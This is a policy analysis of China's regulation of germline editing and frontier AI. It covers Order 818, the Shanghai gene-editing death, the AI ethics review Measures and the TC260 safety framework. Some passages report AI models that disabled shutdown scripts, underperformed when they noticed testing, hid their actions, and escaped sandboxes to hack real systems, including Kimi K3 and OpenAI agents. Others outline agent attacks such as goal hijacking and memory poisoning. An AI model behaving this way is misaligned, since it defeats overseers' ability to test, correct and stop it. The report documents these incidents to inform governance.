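| May 2026 | Order 818 | National register and heavy penalties for trials of new biomedical techniques | 7 years 5 months |

The Biosecurity Law also allows research bans of ten years to life.

The new offence in Article 336 carries up to three years in prison, or three to seven years in especially serious cases. It applies to anyone, which matters more than the longer sentence. Prosecutors could convict He Jiankui of illegal medical practice only because he was not a doctor, so a licensed fertility specialist might have escaped that charge. The offence covers implanting an edited embryo but leaves laboratory research legal. The law does not define "serious", so judges must decide what qualifies.

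The 2024 guideline calls clinical research on germline editing "irresponsible and not permitted", according to *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’* (Wei, 2024). As a guideline, it relies on other rules for penalties, which Order 818 provides. A hospital that runs a prohibited trial faces a five-year ban on research of this kind and a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times its illegal gains if those exceed 1 million yuan. The people responsible face bans of ten years to life.

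Order 818 is weaker in one respect than the first draft regulators published. Peng and colleagues explain that in early 2019 the National Health Commission proposed requiring government approval before researchers started clinical work on gene editing. Under the final version, a trial can begin once the hospital's own scientific and ethics committees approve it. The hospital then has five working days to register the trial with the commission, which may suspend it and must end it if it finds major risks. Only routine medical use needs the commission's approval in advance. Gu, Zheng and colleagues write in a law firm note that drug rules kept improving in the six years before Order 818 while the rules for these techniques lagged.

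### "Event-driven" reform and the gaps that remain

Wang and colleagues call such reforms event-driven. Their explanation starts with what lawyers call the pacing problem, the delay between a new technology and the rules for it. Regulators who cannot judge a technology well tend to wait until a scandal forces them to act. Wang and colleagues add that countries move at different speeds, so a researcher can look for the place with the weakest rules.

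China had reacted this way before. In 2016 Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old student with cancer, died after an experimental immunotherapy that cost his family more than 200,000 yuan. He had found the hospital at the top of Baidu's search results. The health commission suspended all unapproved uses of high-risk treatments like his. Within weeks of his death, the internet regulator, the CAC, investigated Baidu and ordered it to change how it ranked medical advertisements. The CAC now regulates Baidu's chatbot, so Wei's case is a closer precedent for AI than the gene-editing case.

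Rules written in response to a scandal tend to be narrowly fitted to it. After 2018, legislators made implanting edited embryos a specific crime but left routine oversight of gene therapy mostly to hospitals. Peng and colleagues said in 2022 that no single law covered germline editing and that it was unclear which agency was in charge. Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, still finds scattered rules and overlapping regulators, and argues that prosecutors would struggle to collect evidence about such specialised work. Order 818 addresses part of this criticism by putting the health commission in charge of trials nationwide.

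### He Jiankui's return to research

He left prison in 2022 and was soon promoting a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. He planned to raise 50 million yuan from charity and begin a clinical trial by March 2025. In February 2023 he spoke at an online meeting for Chinese academics run by the University of Kent, but he spent less than two minutes on this research and refused to answer questions. The organisers, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023), reported in *Looking Back into the Future* that nobody could say what restrictions the authorities had placed on his work or who enforced them. They also thought censorship had helped him, because most people in China avoided discussing him in public and so his claims on social media went unchallenged.

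NPR's *His baby gene editing shocked ethicists. Now he's in the lab again* (2023) describes He Jiankui in a mostly empty shared office on the edge of Beijing. By 2024, he had told the Japanese newspaper Mainichi Shimbun that he had resumed research on editing embryos to treat genetic diseases and was following international rules, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Challenging bioethical taboos* (2024). A March 2025 Wall Street Journal article, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, said that he had no academic post and would not name his funders. He has also said that the government took his passport.

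Early in 2026, WIRED's *Baby Maker* reported that He Jiankui had an independent laboratory in south Beijing and was talking about editing embryos to prevent Alzheimer's disease. He also claimed that a drug company had taken over his Duchenne research. He has not published results, and there is no public evidence that he has implanted another embryo. Implanting one could now send him to prison for up to seven years. Laboratory work on embryos remains legal, so the authorities may have no grounds to stop him, but they have never explained publicly how they supervise him.

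### A child's death in Shanghai

A more recent case tests both the new rules and the idea of a lone offender. In March 2025 a six-year-old girl died at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, seven days after doctors infused a gene-editing treatment into her spinal fluid. She had a rare condition that slowed her development but did not threaten her life. The treatment targeted her brain cells, so she could not have passed the change on to any children. Zilong Qiu, a well-known neuroscientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University's medical school, led the project, and the girl's parents paid $860,000 towards it.

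On 23 July 2026, Borrell's *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* broke the story of a girl's death in a gene-editing trial, as part of a joint investigation by *Science* and the website Retraction Watch. The trial had not needed approval from national regulators. Qiu's team had published its animal research in *Nature* in February without mentioning the girl. McCarthy's CNN report, *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*, says that the hospital's ethics committee approved the trial before the final results of a monkey study were available. The committee later concluded that the treatment had definitely contributed to the girl's death.

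The medical school announced an inquiry within days, and Shanghai's government set up its own. On 13 November the city's investigators reported that the researchers had not promptly disclosed safety results and had left negative findings out of the paper. They found no fabricated data, but said the hospital's scientific and ethics reviews were inadequate and the family's consent was flawed. Xinhua reported that some staff had also accepted money and gifts worth about 1.06 million yuan from the family, which they had since returned or handed over. Qiu and one colleague lost their jobs and cannot take part in state research programmes for five years. The city also ordered special inspections of similar trials, which Caixin read as a sign of tighter supervision.

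A district health department had already fined the hospital about $3,600 in September 2025 for poor oversight and for registering the trial incorrectly. The dismissals came only after the case became public. The later inquiry was more thorough and found new faults, which may partly explain the harsher punishment, but a child had already died when the district imposed such a small fine.

Joy Zhang, who studies science governance at the University of Kent and helped organise the 2023 meeting, told CNN that the case was "much more worrying" than He Jiankui's because it involved established scientists at a leading university. He Jiankui had forged his ethics approval, whereas the Shanghai team obtained a real one and the committee still failed. This favours the system explanation, at least for clinical gene-editing research in general.

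The failures in the gene-edited babies case were much like those in an earlier American trial, so the case does not show that the problem is peculiar to China. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Investigators found that the researchers had not properly reported earlier side effects, and that the consent form had left out the deaths of monkeys in related tests. The lead scientist had founded a company with a financial interest in the work. American regulators halted the university's gene therapy trials within months. The American public learned of the death within weeks, while the Chinese public waited sixteen months.

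Order 818 took effect on 1 May 2026, too late to apply to the girl's case. It forbids charging participants for research and requires hospitals to report a severe reaction to the national health commission within five working days. If it had applied, the commission would have had about two months between the ethics approval and the injection to examine the plan. It is impossible to know whether the commission would have used that time well.

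### Did the money keep coming?

The gene-edited babies case only partly fits a pattern that the genomics record suggests and that can be tested on AI: China leaves rules loose while a field grows, tightens them within days of a public scandal, and keeps funding the field. The first part fits fairly well, although a ban existed on paper from 2003. But the rules took years to tighten. Officials stopped He Jiankui's work in three days, then took more than two years to make it a specific crime and more than seven to regulate similar trials nationwide.

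The funding part has support but is harder to measure. Li reports that the central government's bioeconomy plan for 2021 to 2025 named gene editing as a strategic technology and gave it substantial resources, but he cites no amounts. State-owned investors bought new shares in BGI Genomics in 2020, though they may have been betting on Covid testing. CNN cites Chinese researchers who counted more than a thousand hospital-run trials of cell and gene therapies since 2015, with over 30,000 participants. The field is busy, but the count does not separate trials from before and after the scandal.

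Order 818 is better evidence of what the state wanted. In it, the state promises to support new biomedical techniques and speed up approval of treatments for life-threatening diseases that have no effective therapy. Sun Yat-sen University's *China’s New Biomedical Regulation Changes the Game* describes these provisions as "green lights" alongside the regulation's "red lines". The sources contain no evidence of a funding cut after 2018, though they would not reveal a small or temporary one.

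If frontier AI follows the same course, the government would order a halt within days of a public disaster but pass specific laws only years later, and funding for other developers would continue. An accident that stayed private might lead to a fine as small as the one in Shanghai.

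## How did ethics rules from the life sciences come to cover AI?

While health officials worked on Order 818, other parts of the Chinese government built a general system of ethics review for science, and in 2026 they extended it to AI with detailed rules. The link between the two fields is unusually direct because seven of the ten bodies that signed the AI rules had also signed the general rules in 2023, and the AI rules rely on the general ones for much of their procedure. It is less clear how much of this resulted from the gene-edited babies.

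### A national committee and the 2022 Opinions

In July 2019, eight months after He Jiankui announced the births of gene-edited babies, a Communist Party reform commission chaired by Xi Jinping approved a plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. The official summary of the meeting covered science in general and did not mention him, but the timing suggests that the scandal influenced the decision. That May, four Chinese bioethicists had argued in *Nature* that the case showed China needed to overhaul its ethics oversight. The committee later formed subcommittees for the life sciences, medicine and AI, which put AI and gene editing under the same national body.

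China would probably have had some ethics rules for AI even without the He Jiankui scandal. The national AI plan of July 2017, published sixteen months before the scandal, promised ethical norms for the field. An expert committee on AI governance issued them in September 2021, and the science ministry's announcement lists six basic requirements, including fairness, privacy and human control. A few months later, the internet regulator (the CAC) and three other bodies told companies that run recommendation algorithms to set up ethics review.

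In March 2022 the central offices of the Party and the State Council issued the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics, which instruct officials but are not law. The Opinions made the life sciences, medicine and AI the priorities for new ethics legislation and told institutions doing sensitive research in those fields to set up ethics committees. They also called for a list of high-risk activities and for outside experts to check the results of some ethics reviews.

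The evidence that the scandal led to the Opinions is circumstantial. The Opinions addressed weaknesses the case had exposed, such as reviews that nobody outside the institution checked, but they came more than three years later and covered far more than biology.

### The 2023 Measures

In September 2023, the science ministry (MOST) and nine other bodies issued trial Measures that turned the Opinions into a procedure and took effect that December. The Party's Central Science and Technology Commission had agreed to the text, according to the ministries' notice. CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), lists seven activities that cannot start without expert re-examination, a second review organised by government.

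| Activity on the 2023 list | Field | On the 2026 AI list? |
|---|---|---|
| Creating new species with a major impact on health, values or the environment | Life sciences | No |
| Putting human stem cells into animal embryos and growing them in the womb | Life sciences | No |
| Basic research that changes the DNA of human eggs, sperm or early embryos | Life sciences | No |
| Clinical studies of brain implants for neurological and mental illness | Medicine | No |
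| Human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health | AI | Yes |
| Algorithms and applications that can mobilise or steer public opinion | AI | Yes |
| Highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk | AI | Yes |

The list places germline editing, the field He Jiankui worked in, a few lines above autonomous AI. It covers only basic germline research, because other rules forbid implanting an edited embryo.

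The item on public opinion has a different origin. In November 2018, eleven days before the news about the babies broke, the CAC and the police ministry published a rule requiring security assessments for online services with the capacity for "social mobilisation". The 2023 list uses much the same phrase. Officials worried about what people might read and organise online well before they added this concern to a system for reviewing research.

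The committee procedure came mainly from medicine. In *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, a commentary in a Chinese medical ethics journal, Zhou, Sun and Zhou (2024) note that China's earlier ethics rules were concentrated in medicine and the life sciences. They also point out that the 2023 Measures made approval easier. The health authorities' rules require votes from more than half of all committee members, whereas the Measures require two-thirds of those who attend, with at least five present. A committee of fifteen could therefore need only four votes instead of eight. Zhou and colleagues explain the change as a concession to institutions outside medicine with new or small committees.

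The first violation listed in the Measures, obtaining approval "through fraud or forgery", closely fits He Jiankui's case. But any ethics rule would probably forbid forgery, so this does not prove that the drafters had him in mind.

### From a draft for AI to the 2026 Measures

In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and ten other bodies published draft ethics rules for AI alone. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates the draft. The final trial version is dated 20 March 2026, according to *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, and appeared in early April. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, has a full translation in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

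The final version is stricter than the draft. It separates human well-being from the other criteria and adds privacy, which makes six criteria instead of five. It also drops the draft's condition that only institutions "with the necessary prerequisites" must set up committees. The relevant article refers back to the 2023 Measures, which require committees only where research touches ethically sensitive areas, so Geopolitechs' commentary goes too far in concluding that every AI developer must now have one.

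The official reasons for the AI Measures do not include the gene-edited babies. MIIT's explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), cites the 2022 Opinions, the 2023 Measures, a Party meeting in July 2024, and the growing problems of algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes. *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), by CCID, a research institute under the ministry, gave three reasons for action: the Party leadership's demands, practical problems, and requests from companies. It also named loss of control as one of five types of ethical risk from AI.

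The scandal's influence seems to weaken with each step. It probably sped up the creation of the national committee and helped shape the Opinions, but there would have been good reasons to write the AI Measures without it. All six of the Measures' review criteria have counterparts in the 2021 norms for AI, although transparency appears there only among the more detailed requirements. AI officials supplied most of the standards, while the committees, expert re-examination and follow-up reviews came through the general system that developed after 2018.

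### How a review would work

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou plans to train a large model that can operate computer systems by itself for days, and hopes to sell it to hospitals. The Measures apply to AI research and development in mainland China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health or the environment, among other things. They set no threshold for computing power, so the company has to assess the risks itself and decide whether it needs a review, which in this case it fairly clearly does.

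The project leader applies to the company's ethics committee. The application describes the algorithms, the sources of data and funding, the testing methods, and the expected products and users. It includes a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow the rules. A company without an adequate committee can use an outside service centre that local or national officials have set up.

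The draft called for an assessment of risks from the technology's "intended use, misuse, and abuse." In Geopolitechs' translation, the final version mentions only risks from its expected application. If the translations are accurate, this change seriously weakens the review of a model that criminals could use for hacking. The committee could still ask about misuse, but the company would not have to raise it.

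The committee must have at least seven members, including people from outside the company and experts in AI, its applications, ethics and law. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, gives the minimum as five, but five is the number who must attend the meeting. Two members can review a project that is no riskier than everyday life. The Hangzhou company's project would need a full meeting, where the committee would consider six criteria.

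| Criterion | What the committee might ask the company |
|---|---|
| Human well-being | Do the benefits to hospitals justify the risk of a harmful mistake? |
| Fairness | Could the choice of training data lead to worse decisions for some patients? |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Does the model cope with unusual situations, and can hospital staff interrupt it? |
| Transparency and explainability | Will hospitals know how it works and when it is likely to fail? |
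| Accountability and traceability | Do the logs show who or what caused an error? |
| Privacy | How does the company protect any patient records it uses? |

The 2023 Measures' two-thirds rule still applies because the AI Measures don't set their own, so if five members attend, four must vote in favour. A project could therefore pass even if an outside member voted against it. The criteria also set no pass mark. Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told a conference in November 2026 that technology ethics had consensus but lacked action, because its principles came without concrete measures (Science and Technology Daily's *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026)).

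The committee has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it, and may take longer on complex cases. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal. If the appeal succeeds, a new decision follows within seven working days.

The company must then determine whether its project needs expert re-examination. The list annexed to the AI Measures contains the three AI items from 2023, almost unchanged. A highly autonomous system for hospitals should qualify. If the company planned a general coding assistant, it could argue that its model was not meant for situations involving safety or health, even if customers later used it in them. Under the 2023 Measures, the company's own committee decides whether a project is on the list.

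For a listed project, the company applies to the provincial government, which organises a panel of at least five experts. Central state-owned companies apply to a ministry instead. Nobody from the company's committee may sit on the panel, and panel members must declare any interest in the project. They check whether the committee followed the rules and judged the risks reasonably, but must also consider "the actual situation of China's S&T development". Two-thirds of the whole panel must agree to approve the project. The panel has 30 days to respond, after which the company's committee makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion.

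The two reviews together could take about 60 days, plus the time to prepare the papers. That is much less time than it takes to build a computing cluster, but a company racing its rivals would notice the delay. After approval, the company has 30 days to register the project on a national platform, and the committee must review it again at least every six months, or every twelve months for unlisted projects. Moonshot has been releasing major models about every six months, so a developer at that pace could finish one model and start the next between reviews. The project leader must report any change in the risks without waiting for the next review, and the committee can suspend the work.

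### An exemption for products the state already regulates

The Hangzhou company might avoid the expert panel. Article 26 of the AI Measures lets a company skip expert re-examination if the activity already goes through a state registration, filing or approval process that covers ethics. The article mentions the rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. MIIT says the exemption is meant to reduce the burden on companies.

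Duplicate reviews would waste time, but these two reviews happen at different stages. A company files a chatbot with the CAC after training the model and before offering it to the public, while an expert panel is supposed to consider the project before it begins. The text does not settle whether a planned CAC filing is enough to trigger the exemption. If it is, a developer could train a very capable model without any outsider having examined the plan.

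Oddly, the exemption might also mean that a company training a listed model only for internal research needs the expert panel, while a company planning to offer a similar model to millions of people does not. This is because the internal model does not have to be filed as a public service. Keeping the panel for internal models would be useful because a dangerous model can do damage before its release, though MIIT does not give this as a reason.

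### What happens to a company that ignores the rules?

The AI Measures contain no fines of their own. The draft relied mainly on the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, and the final version adds the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Some of these allow heavy penalties, such as the personal information law's maximum fine of 50 million yuan or 5 percent of a company's annual turnover. But these laws mostly punish leaks, insecure systems and the misuse of data, and a company could skip an ethics review without doing any of these.

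In that case, the science law is probably the most relevant. It lets officials order a correction, take back public money, confiscate illegal income, publicise the offence and bar the offender from state-funded projects for a time. A ban on state research grants would do little to deter DeepSeek, which raised about 150 billion yuan from investors in 2026. The fines and research bans in Order 818 are a much stronger deterrent for a hospital.

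The lack of specific penalties does not make the rules voluntary, because officials can put pressure on an AI company in other ways, such as delaying its CAC filing. But AI companies mostly cannot look up the penalties for a violation, as a scientist planning a gene-editing trial can.

### Would the system have stopped He Jiankui?

If a project like He Jiankui's were on today's list, a provincial panel would also review it. The 2023 Measures allow the panel to ask the hospital's ethics committee to explain its decision, which could expose a forged approval.

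But he would probably not have applied. Zhou and colleagues consider it unrealistic to rely on researchers and institutions to report their own listed projects, because researchers avoid review, deliberately or not, and institutions miss projects or report them late. The national platform does not solve this, since institutions register projects there after approval.

A frontier AI developer would find it harder to work in secret than He Jiankui did. Training a large model takes thousands of chips and many employees, and the company usually wants to sell the result. Regulators could therefore ask data centres to report very large training runs, but the AI Measures do not require such reports.

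The Shanghai gene-editing trial is a better test, because a real ethics committee approved it before the final monkey results were available. An AI company's committee would always be in a similar position, because it has to approve a project before the model exists and can examine the plans for testing but not the results. The protection therefore depends on follow-up reviews and on the same committee's willingness to stop a project after the company has spent heavily on it.

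The Measures require institutions to let their committees work independently, but committee members who work for the company still have an interest in its success. In a start-up, they could lose their jobs if a model failed. Local officials also have a stake in local companies. The panel for DeepSeek would come from Zhejiang, whose government has strong reasons to want the province's most famous AI company to succeed. Shenzhen's government supported He Jiankui's career for similar reasons.

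A defender of the system could reply that the company's committee is only the first reviewer, and that outsiders then review the most dangerous projects. Zhou and colleagues describe expert re-examination as a move away from letting researchers and their institutions decide. Unlike the draft, the final AI Measures also forbid a service centre from carrying out both reviews of the same project.

The defender could add that committees spread expertise. MIIT counts more than 6,600 AI companies in China, far more than any panel could examine, and a committee makes each company write down its risks and find people who understand law and ethics. Employees also know their company's model better than outsiders do. Other countries rely on similar arrangements. American universities run their own ethics boards for research on people, and American AI developers largely carry out their own safety reviews.

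Much of this reply is convincing, but it depends on which projects reach the panel. If committees read the list narrowly or the CAC exemption covers most chatbots, outside experts will rarely see the largest models. Expertise also varies, even in medicine, which has had ethics committees the longest. Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University said in August 2026 that medical ethics committees varied widely in ability and should bring in consultants on new technologies they did not understand (China Science Daily's *AI与伦理* (2026)).

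### Are companies setting up committees?

The best available numbers predate the AI Measures. They come from *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (Xia, Wang and Ge, 2026), which surveyed 313 Chinese institutions between May and July 2024, about six months after the 2023 Measures took effect.

| Type of institution | Number surveyed | Had an ethics committee | Committees with fewer than seven members |
|---|---|---|---|
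| Hospitals and other health institutions | 53 | 100% | None |
| Universities | 99 | 86.9% | 10 |
| Research institutes | 72 | 77.8% | 9 |
| Companies | 89 | 19.1% | 13 |

Only 17 of the 89 companies had a committee, and only four of those committees were large enough to meet the rules. Yet 84 companies said they assessed the risks of their research, which suggests that many either did so without a committee or interpreted the question loosely.

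The sample came from institutions that had worked on state-funded biomedical research projects, not mainly from AI companies. These institutions had more reason than a typical software company to know about ethics review, so AI companies as a group were probably no better prepared in 2024. Zhou and colleagues wrote that year that most AI and big-data companies had almost no ethics oversight, and that some organisations that knew about the requirement avoided it. A few large companies were exceptions. SenseTime, which makes image-recognition software, set up an AI ethics committee in 2020, and Alibaba set up a technology ethics committee in 2022.

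After the AI Measures came out, MIIT started a trial programme in May 2026 in provinces with national AI pilot zones, to help institutions form ethics committees and to work out how service centres should operate (Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026)). In August the ministry said it was organising AI ethics reviews in several cities (The Beijing News' *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026)). Soul, a social app that uses AI to keep its users company, set up an AI ethics committee in June (澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026)).

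Much of the support for smaller companies was not yet in place. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reported in August that the ministry's think tank was still preparing its service centre, more than four months after the rules took effect. Local governments had also started late. Shanghai, one of China's main centres for biotechnology and AI, formed its first city-level ethics committee only in 2025, according to the city's science commission (上海市科学技术委员会).

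Regulators do not appear to have published any case in which an ethics review stopped or changed a frontier AI project, or any penalty for skipping a review. Companies have until 31 March 2027 to report on their committees' work and their listed projects in 2026, the first year of the AI Measures. The reports go to the national platform, and the rules do not require anyone to publish them.

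## How does China handle the severe risks of frontier AI?

An ethics committee reviews a frontier model before the company builds it. Chinese officials enforce the rules for releasing a finished model to the public much more actively, and most of those rules concern what the model outputs. For severe risks, such as a model helping criminals attack a power grid or escaping its developer's control, officials rely mainly on voluntary guidance. But that guidance has become detailed, and it came before any known AI disaster in China.

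### Registration before release

Under the CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI, a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator before launch. In practice, this covers nearly every public chatbot. The company tests its model against the same 2024 technical standard that governs training data. It then applies to the CAC's provincial office, which runs its own tests before passing the file to Beijing.

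The standard lists 31 risks in five categories: political and other forbidden content, discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of harmless ones, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

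No item on the list concerns a model's ability to hack, help build a weapon or evade its operators, though testers could classify some dangerous answers under headings such as promoting terrorism. The measures also do not cover research. Jeremy Daum, who runs the blog China Law Translate, thought this narrow scope might mean Beijing saw itself in an AI race (Teng, 2023).

Newer rules extend the same approach. According to the University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI*, providers of human-like services such as virtual companions must carry out a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when they reach 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. The user thresholds measure a service's reach rather than its model's capabilities.

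In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry, MIIT, invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). It will use automated stress tests and human checks to score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the 2024 standard, so the centre probably reused that list. If so, the benchmark would measure much the same things more rigorously. Its tests of "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, would still be useful against severe risks, because a criminal who wants help with an attack may need a jailbreak to get it.

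### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's fullest official account of severe AI risks is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, issued on 14 September 2026. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance.

The two earlier versions already covered loss of control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In 2024 the drafters could not rule out that a future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In 2025 they added that a sudden leap in its intelligence might come first.

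By 2026 TC260 was citing incidents from industry reports. Some models had disabled a shutdown script to finish a task. Others had noticed they were being tested and deliberately done worse or hidden what they had done. Models trying to raise their test scores had also broken out of isolated environments and hacked real systems. TC260 does not name the models, but in July OpenAI's agents had escaped and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The committee also warns that AI has begun to show a "self-accelerating" trend as models help improve themselves, and that its progress might outrun human control.

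For agents, TC260 describes four weak points:

- **Permissions:** an attacker may steal them, or the user may grant too many.
- **Planning:** the agent may misunderstand its instructions, or someone may hijack its goal.
- **Tools:** the software an agent calls may contain malicious code.
- **Memory:** false information in an agent's stored notes can corrupt later decisions.

It also describes an agent that decides by itself to attack a computer system while pursuing a legitimate task. An appendix sets out how to manage the risks of agents.

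TC260 points out that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that the developer can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards. Its list of safety risks even includes foreign export controls that cut off chips and software, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. TC260 wants humans to keep control of AI at all times, but it calls promoting innovation the top priority.

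The framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark. The Carnegie Endowment similarly thought the 2025 version could preview technical standards and possibly regulation. This is plausible because TC260 also wrote the 2024 standard that companies must meet to register. TC260 could turn some of the framework's risks into test questions without waiting for a new law.

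Guidance on agents is becoming more specific. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines that leave final decisions to users and tell developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. TC260 had earlier drafted a practice guide on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly in China, after an official warning about it was shared more than 100,000 times on WeChat, according to *AI Safety in China #26* from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a standards body's 90-page report that maps 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards.

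It is harder to judge how seriously officials take the risk of losing control of AI. Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". But a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control of very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). Hacking seems to worry officials more. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

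### Is an AI law coming?

In 2023 the State Council planned to send a draft AI law to the legislature, but its later plans used vaguer wording. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led one of the scholarly drafts of an AI law, argues that the approach is evolving rather than stalling, and that officials may add AI provisions to many existing laws (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*).

In October 2025, legislators added an article on AI to China's Cybersecurity Law. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the article commits the government to supporting AI research, improving ethics guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring. It places no new duties on developers.

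Two legal scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, described a similar sequence in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), in which China would regulate particular uses first and pass a general law when conditions allow. Over the next three to five years, they want lawmakers to move registration and security assessment into higher-level legislation, which would make them easier to enforce. If officials share that timetable, a general AI law is still years away. A Chinese diplomat told a UN meeting in August 2026 that research on legislation was speeding up. In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reported plans for safety standards that would start at the development stage, but gave no date.

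Courts have moved a little faster. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first document on AI disputes, which covers deepfakes, personal data, algorithmic price discrimination and accidents with self-driving cars (Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026)). A software provider is liable for harm only if it is at fault. According to Yablonskaya's *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (2026), the court adds in its commentary that developers and providers owe a higher duty of care as a system becomes more autonomous. This could matter a good deal if an agent causes damage, but liability would apply only afterwards.

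### Whom have officials punished?

The known penalties are mostly for content and labelling. In June 2025 the CAC said that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. The campaign's targets included face-swapping tools and services that had skipped registration. Since September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on AI-generated material and hidden labels in the files. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) names labelling as a main driver of stricter enforcement in 2026. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the apps penalised for labelling violations included Jianying, a video editor, and Jimeng AI, an image and video generator. Both belong to ByteDance, so regulators have enforced the labelling rules against large companies too.

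Companies also respond to rules before anyone punishes them. Some large platforms suspended their role-playing agents while they reviewed the new rules on human-like AI (IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*).

Regulators do not appear to have published a penalty against any company because its model was too good at hacking, could help make a weapon or escaped a test. Chinese law contains no specific offence for such a penalty, so the absence of cases does not show that the models are safe. A defender of the system could fairly say that fake videos and fraud harm people every day, whereas disasters from frontier models remain mostly hypothetical.

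Officials may also apply pressure in private. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites a July Reuters report that the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at those meetings reportedly suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. On this account, they were worried at least partly about losing technology to foreigners.

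### What the companies do

Chinese developers publish less about severe risks than the leading American ones. In Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu signed an international pledge to publish a framework describing which risks it would consider intolerable, but it does not appear to have done so. Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, neither of which has a leading commercial model, published the best-known Chinese framework in July 2025. Thirteen companies have signed commitments on the safety of agents.

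Chinese companies also vary in how much they disclose about safety testing. DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature* included safety tests of its R1 model, mostly for harmful answers and jailbreaks. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing an unnamed source, reported that the company had also tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but had not published the results. Alibaba has described its alignment work and its red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*). In August 2026, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* described a new top-level unit, though most of its listed work concerns training data.

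*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* judges all of China's frontier companies to have worse safety and transparency practices than Elon Musk's xAI, though this may already be too harsh on Moonshot. According to the paper, a binding law at least as strong as California's would make China's calls for international cooperation more credible.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted its weights eleven days later. In August, K3 bypassed a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. American and British government testers rated K3 well behind the best American models at hacking, but found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

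In October Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for its next major model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to curb the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Such filtering has limits, because a model that writes and repairs software well has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

Still, filtering suits open-weight models better than the usual safeguard of training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing, often cheaply. Restoring knowledge that was filtered out is harder, because an attacker has to collect the material and train the model on it. No published Chinese rule required Moonshot to filter.

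Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, another sign that companies are becoming more careful. Concordia AI, which reported the staged release, also tests leading models from China and elsewhere. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August its risk scores had risen severalfold.

### Could registration stop a dangerous model?

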